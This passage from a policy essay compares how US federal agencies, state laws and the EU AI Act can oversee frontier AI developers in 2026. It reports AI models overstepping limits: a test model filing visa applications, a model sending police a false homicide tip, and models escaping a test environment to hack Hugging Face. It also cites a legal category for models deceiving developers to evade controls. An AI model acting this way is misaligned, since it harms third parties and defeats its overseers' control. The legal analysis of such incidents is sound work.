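New York has put a small part of Hadfield's plan into law by opening a register of large frontier developers. Those developers' legal duties in the state begin on 1 January 2027. No American agency has general authority over frontier models, so federal officials rely on a voluntary accord and on statutes that Congress wrote to address dishonest business practices and sensitive exports. The European Union has a standing regulator for the most capable models, but the regulator has been able to enforce its rules only since August 2026.

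| Regime | Who may fill gaps in the rules? | Who may act before harm? | What follows a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | The companies, in talks with a federal task force | The companies | No legal penalty |
| Federal Trade Commission Act | The FTC, case by case, subject to the courts | The FTC, if injury to consumers is likely | Usually an order first, then fines for breaking the order |
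| Export controls | The Commerce Department, sometimes by private letter | The Commerce Department | Civil or criminal penalties |
| State laws in California, New York and Illinois | The legislatures, the developers' own safety plans and, in New York, a new state office | Nobody can block a release | Civil penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation in New York |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission, subject to the EU's courts | The Commission, through its AI Office | Fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher |

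### A voluntary accord with deadlines

President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI, on 29 September 2026. The companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Under the accord, each company should have internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and that keep them from breaking into other systems. An internal team and an outside auditor should each check those controls. An independent board committee should receive the reports and make sure the problems are fixed.

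This is mostly Type I wording, and the companies will fill its gaps themselves. They have agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord allows that laws or regulations may eventually make sense, but it creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding". Vice President Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told reporters that the accord was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

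The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed on dates with the administration's task force, the Super Intelligence Force. By 31 December each company is to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should "aim" to have held a board committee meeting. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

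These deadlines are in an awkward order, because companies will hire auditors a month before they need minimum standards for the auditors to check. An auditor can use the month to learn how the company works, but it will then measure the company against standards the company wrote.

Jay Clayton, who chaired the SEC from 2017 to 2020 and is now director of national intelligence, leads the task force. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, is one of its vice chairs. The charter it adopted on 15 October gives it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle the technology. It has asked the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). Members discussed no new laws or rules at the first meeting, but another vice chair, the defence official Emil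 Michael, is to build a system for companies to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards), according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

A week before that meeting, the task force had tried to make reporting compulsory by announcement. Anthropic had disclosed that one of its test models submitted 20 visa applications through a public form on the State Department's website, and police in Philadelphia had received a false homicide tip from an Anthropic model. The task force's leaders declared that it was "not optional" for AI companies to report all such incidents immediately and repair the damage. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) printed the statement in full and noted that it did not make clear how the government would enforce it.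 The statement named no statute that gave the task force this power.

A company would still be unwise to ignore the accord. Ferguson's agency sent subpoenas to two of the signatories five days later, and the Commerce Department had already shown in June that it could take a model out of use. Companies that ignore the accord could therefore face sanctions, but under laws that have little to do with its terms. The London Stock Exchange also tightened its rules partly because the government might otherwise intervene. But Parliament could have legislated on the subject of those rules, whereas the American government has so far threatened AI companies with powers designed for other purposes.

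### The FTC's open-ended statute

The FTC's main statute, a very broad Type I law, prohibits "unfair or deceptive" practices in commerce. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. Because the test covers likely injury, the FTC can act before anyone is hurt. It can also open an investigation without a complaint.

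The FTC opened an investigation into AI companies in the summer of 2026. An FTC spokesperson later confirmed subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Each subpoena was more than 50 pages long and requested documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to Curi (2026) in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. On 26 October the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Anthropic has warned that the investigation could be expensive and could force it to change how it designs models, according to Curi (2026) in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

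The FTC can use these subpoenas to get records that a private plaintiff might wait years to see. It would still have to argue in a case what counts as an unfair safety practice, as it has done with computer security. Hackers stole payment card data from more than 600,000 customers of the Wyndham hotel group in 2008 and 2009. When the FTC sued, Wyndham objected that nobody had told it what level of security the law required. A federal appeals court let the case proceed in 2015, and the FTC was able to extend an old statute to poor cybersecurity without a new act of Congress.

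In 2018 another appeals court threw out an FTC order that required LabMD, a medical testing company, to adopt a "reasonable" security programme. The court found that the order did not tell the company what to do or stop doing. The FTC can therefore accuse a company under a vague standard, but the remedy it orders must be fairly precise. An order to run cyber tests on an isolated network would probably be precise enough, but an order to keep models under control might not be.

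The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. Instead, it obtains an order, often lasting 20 years, and can seek penalties if the company breaks it. This works tolerably well for practices that a company repeats, such as misleading advertising, but does little to deter a first violation that could be catastrophic.

The FTC might also make parts of the accord enforceable. If a company told customers that an independent auditor had checked its controls when none had, the FTC could treat the statement as deception. But a company that said nothing about an audit would not face that risk. The states' deception suits against OpenAI have the same weakness.

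*FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) names METR, a non-profit evaluator, as a subject of the investigation alongside the developers. The agency may only want METR's records, which would be useful evidence. But outside evaluators have few staff and work on developers' terms, and some may turn down sensitive work if it brings federal subpoenas. That would hurt both regulators and the accord's auditors, who depend on the same small group of experts.

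### Eighteen days of export controls

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to two of its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied to foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone, as Tech Policy Press explained.

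Two weeks later, Commerce let some "trusted" American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards and future releases. Reuters saw these terms in a letter by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and The Jerusalem Post ran its story as *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*. OpenAI also limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that extensive safety testing was reasonable but that he disliked "the government picking the customers".

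The episode shows that a government can stop a model quickly without an AI regulator, but also that the process can then be opaque. The government did not publish the order, its reasons or its legal basis. According to Just Security, the most likely basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets Commerce tell a company in a private letter that it needs a licence for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Commerce has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China.

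Export rules fit AI models poorly. They treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, but a foreign customer who types a question into Fable 5 receives an answer, not the model. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, Commerce could have argued that particular answers were exports, but its letter required a licence for the models themselves. The dispute resembles the one over whether electricity was a "thing", except that this time an agency stretched the old wording first, and the company had to comply before any court had considered it.

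Anthropic would also have struggled to find a court to do so. The 2018 act exempts export decisions from most of the usual judicial review of federal agencies, although a company can still raise constitutional objections. The limits that *Loper Bright* and the major questions doctrine place on agencies may matter little if a company needs its product back within weeks and chooses to negotiate.

Trump has also issued an executive order that provides for a review period before models are released, according to a client note by the consultancy EY. The order requires the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software vulnerabilities. But an executive order directs federal agencies and can't by itself require a developer to submit a model.

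### Three state laws built on disclosure

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report with each new frontier model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law protects employees who report serious dangers.

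The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own plan. Because developers write these plans, California has given them part of the power to complete the law. They know more than the legislature about which precautions make sense, which is Shavell's argument for liability. But the arrangement rewards vague plans, because a violation is harder to prove when a developer promises "appropriate" testing than when it promises 200 hours of testing.

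New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature first passed would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on the condition that it be amended to remove this ban and bring it close to California's act. New York still goes further than California in two ways. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them and can write rules. Penalties rise from $1 million for a first violation to $3 million for later ones.

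Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. Until then, the auditors hired under the White House Accord will answer to the companies and their boards.

These laws require developers to disclose information and punish those that conceal it or break their published promises, but none lets an official block a model's release. Only New York has an office that resembles a standing regulator. California's Department of Technology will advise the legislature each year on whether to update the definition of a frontier model, but only the legislature can change it. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

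### The European regulator

The EU's AI Act comes closest to the institution that Pistor and Xu recommend. It presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. Developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

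The act leaves many gaps, which the European Commission can fill in several ways. It can change the computing threshold by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the member states can block. It can also publish guidelines. For example, the act does not specify when a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes responsible for the result. Under the guidelines of July 2025, the rough test is whether the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Companies can plan around that figure for now, but the EU's Court of Justice has final authority over what the act means.

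Independent experts drafted a Code of Practice that adds detail. Its safety chapter commits signatories to define in advance which risks they would not accept and to send the AI Office a report on each model around the time of its release. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined to sign. The code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still satisfy the act and convince the Commission that its own methods do so. That binding duty makes the arrangement stronger than the American accord.

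Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own tests on a model and require a developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a developer that refuses. The Commission can act before anyone is harmed, but it does not license models, so a developer can release one without approval and dispute any objections afterwards.

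### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 OpenAI models left a test environment and compromised part of Hugging Face's systems. The incident is a useful test of the powers in the table because it was serious but small enough that the victim could still complain.

Under Californian law, OpenAI may not have had to report the intrusion. SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. The first two are theft of or tampering with a model's weights and loss of control of a model, and each counts only if someone dies or is injured. The third is a catastrophic risk that materialises, meaning a single incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An intrusion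 that injured nobody and cost far less than $1 billion would qualify only under the fourth, and lawyers could dispute whether it did. California also lets members of the public report incidents, so Hugging Face could have reported this one.

European law was no clearer. The AI Act requires reports of serious incidents to the AI Office, but its definition of a serious incident covers death, damage to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights and serious harm to property or the environment, without mentioning cyberattacks. The Code of Practice does mention them, and calls for a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. But the act generally exempts research and testing on models that are not yet on the market, so the duty to report might depend on which of the models involved were already available in Europe. The code refers to managing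 risk over a model's whole life, which suggests that the duty could also cover models not yet released.

If the intruders had reached personal data, privacy laws could also have required a notice. Much of that burden would have fallen on Hugging Face, which held the data, and an authority receiving the notice would have learned more about Hugging Face's security than about OpenAI's tests. No federal rule specifically required OpenAI to report a model's escape from a test. The task force's demand for immediate disclosure came three months later.

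In July, very few officials could have ordered OpenAI to change its testing. The Commission's powers began in August. New York's office had no powers yet, and California's emergency officials can receive reports but can't order a developer to do anything. The FTC could have asked a court for an injunction if it could show that further injury to consumers was likely. The Commerce Department could have acted fastest, having just used export controls against Anthropic. But those controls restrict who may access a technology, so an order under them would not have made the test environment more secure.

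According to Basu, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An inspector with access to internal records might have found those warnings. SB 53 would have protected an employee who reported them to the state, but only if the employee reasonably believed that they revealed a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act.

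Hugging Face had the best claim in court, because it knew who was responsible and negligence law usually compensates repair costs. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, also lets victims sue, but most of its offences require a person to gain access intentionally. OpenAI could reply that it never intended its models to enter anyone's systems. Congress also expressly excluded civil suits under the act over the negligent design of software. A law that lists the acts of human hackers may therefore not cover a similar intrusion by a model, just as the German theft provision did not cover electricity.

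Hugging Face's users would have had weaker claims, because federal courts often dismiss suits by people whose data was exposed but not misused. The EU's new product liability rules would not have helped Hugging Face itself, since only individuals can claim under them. State attorneys general could also sue, and eight did in October, citing the incident.

If the same incident happened in January 2027, a different set of authorities could respond. The Commission could demand OpenAI's records and require safer tests if the act covered the models. The task force would expect a call the same day. New York's 72-hour deadline is shorter than California's, but it would apply only if the incident met the state's definition of a critical safety incident, which is much the same as California's.

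### Too little enforcement and too much

Pistor and Xu's theory predicts under-enforcement where harm could spread widely and nobody has the power both to write rules and to act before harm occurs. In the United States, testing and internal use fit that description best. Near misses are valuable to a regulator because they reveal a danger before many people are hurt, yet the state definitions mostly require death, injury or a billion dollars in damage. An aviation law written this way would require a report after a crash but not after two planes nearly collided. The task force's demand would close much of this gap if Congress made it a statute with a penalty.

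The state penalties are also small for companies of this size. In the earlier example, a developer lost $10 million by delaying a release for a month of tests. A $1 million fine for skipping the tests, even if it were certain, would be only a tenth of that loss. The attorney general might count several violations, and bad publicity could cost more than the fine, but a developer that cares only about the fine would skip the tests and pay it.

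A European fine can be far larger. A developer with a worldwide turnover of 50 billion euros could owe up to 1.5 billion. If skipping the tests saved it 10 million, the maximum fine would deter it as long as the chance of paying exceeded

10 million ÷ 1.5 billion ≈ 0.7 percent

So the Commission could influence developers even while catching only a small share of violations, if developers believed that it would ask for large fines. So far, it has little record for them to judge by. Britain's Department of Trade also had good powers but mostly didn't use them.

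Excess is most likely where the sanction is large and nobody can tell what triggers it, as with the export controls. A developer that earned $50 billion a year from one model would lose about $2.5 billion in revenue if it had to switch the model off for 18 days. This is more than the maximum European fine in the example and 2,500 times California's penalty for one violation. The American government's largest sanction therefore has the fewest published standards and the least review by courts.

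The June order may have been justified. A government that believes an attacker is about to misuse a model can't hold a public consultation first, and Commerce relaxed the order within two weeks. But the order affected many more people than necessary. Commerce restricted access by nationality because that is the kind of restriction export law provides, and American customers who had nothing to do with the threat lost access too.

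Developers will find it hard to learn from an order suspending a model. Uncertainty makes developers more cautious, as in Calfee and Craswell's model, only if taking precautions makes an order less likely. According to Curi, Anthropic told investors to expect it to receive a disproportionate share of government scrutiny. If developers believe that an order depends mainly on their relations with the White House, they will expect lobbying to protect them more than another month of tests would. The task force could weaken that belief by publishing what would lead the government to suspend a model and what a developer would have to show to get it back.
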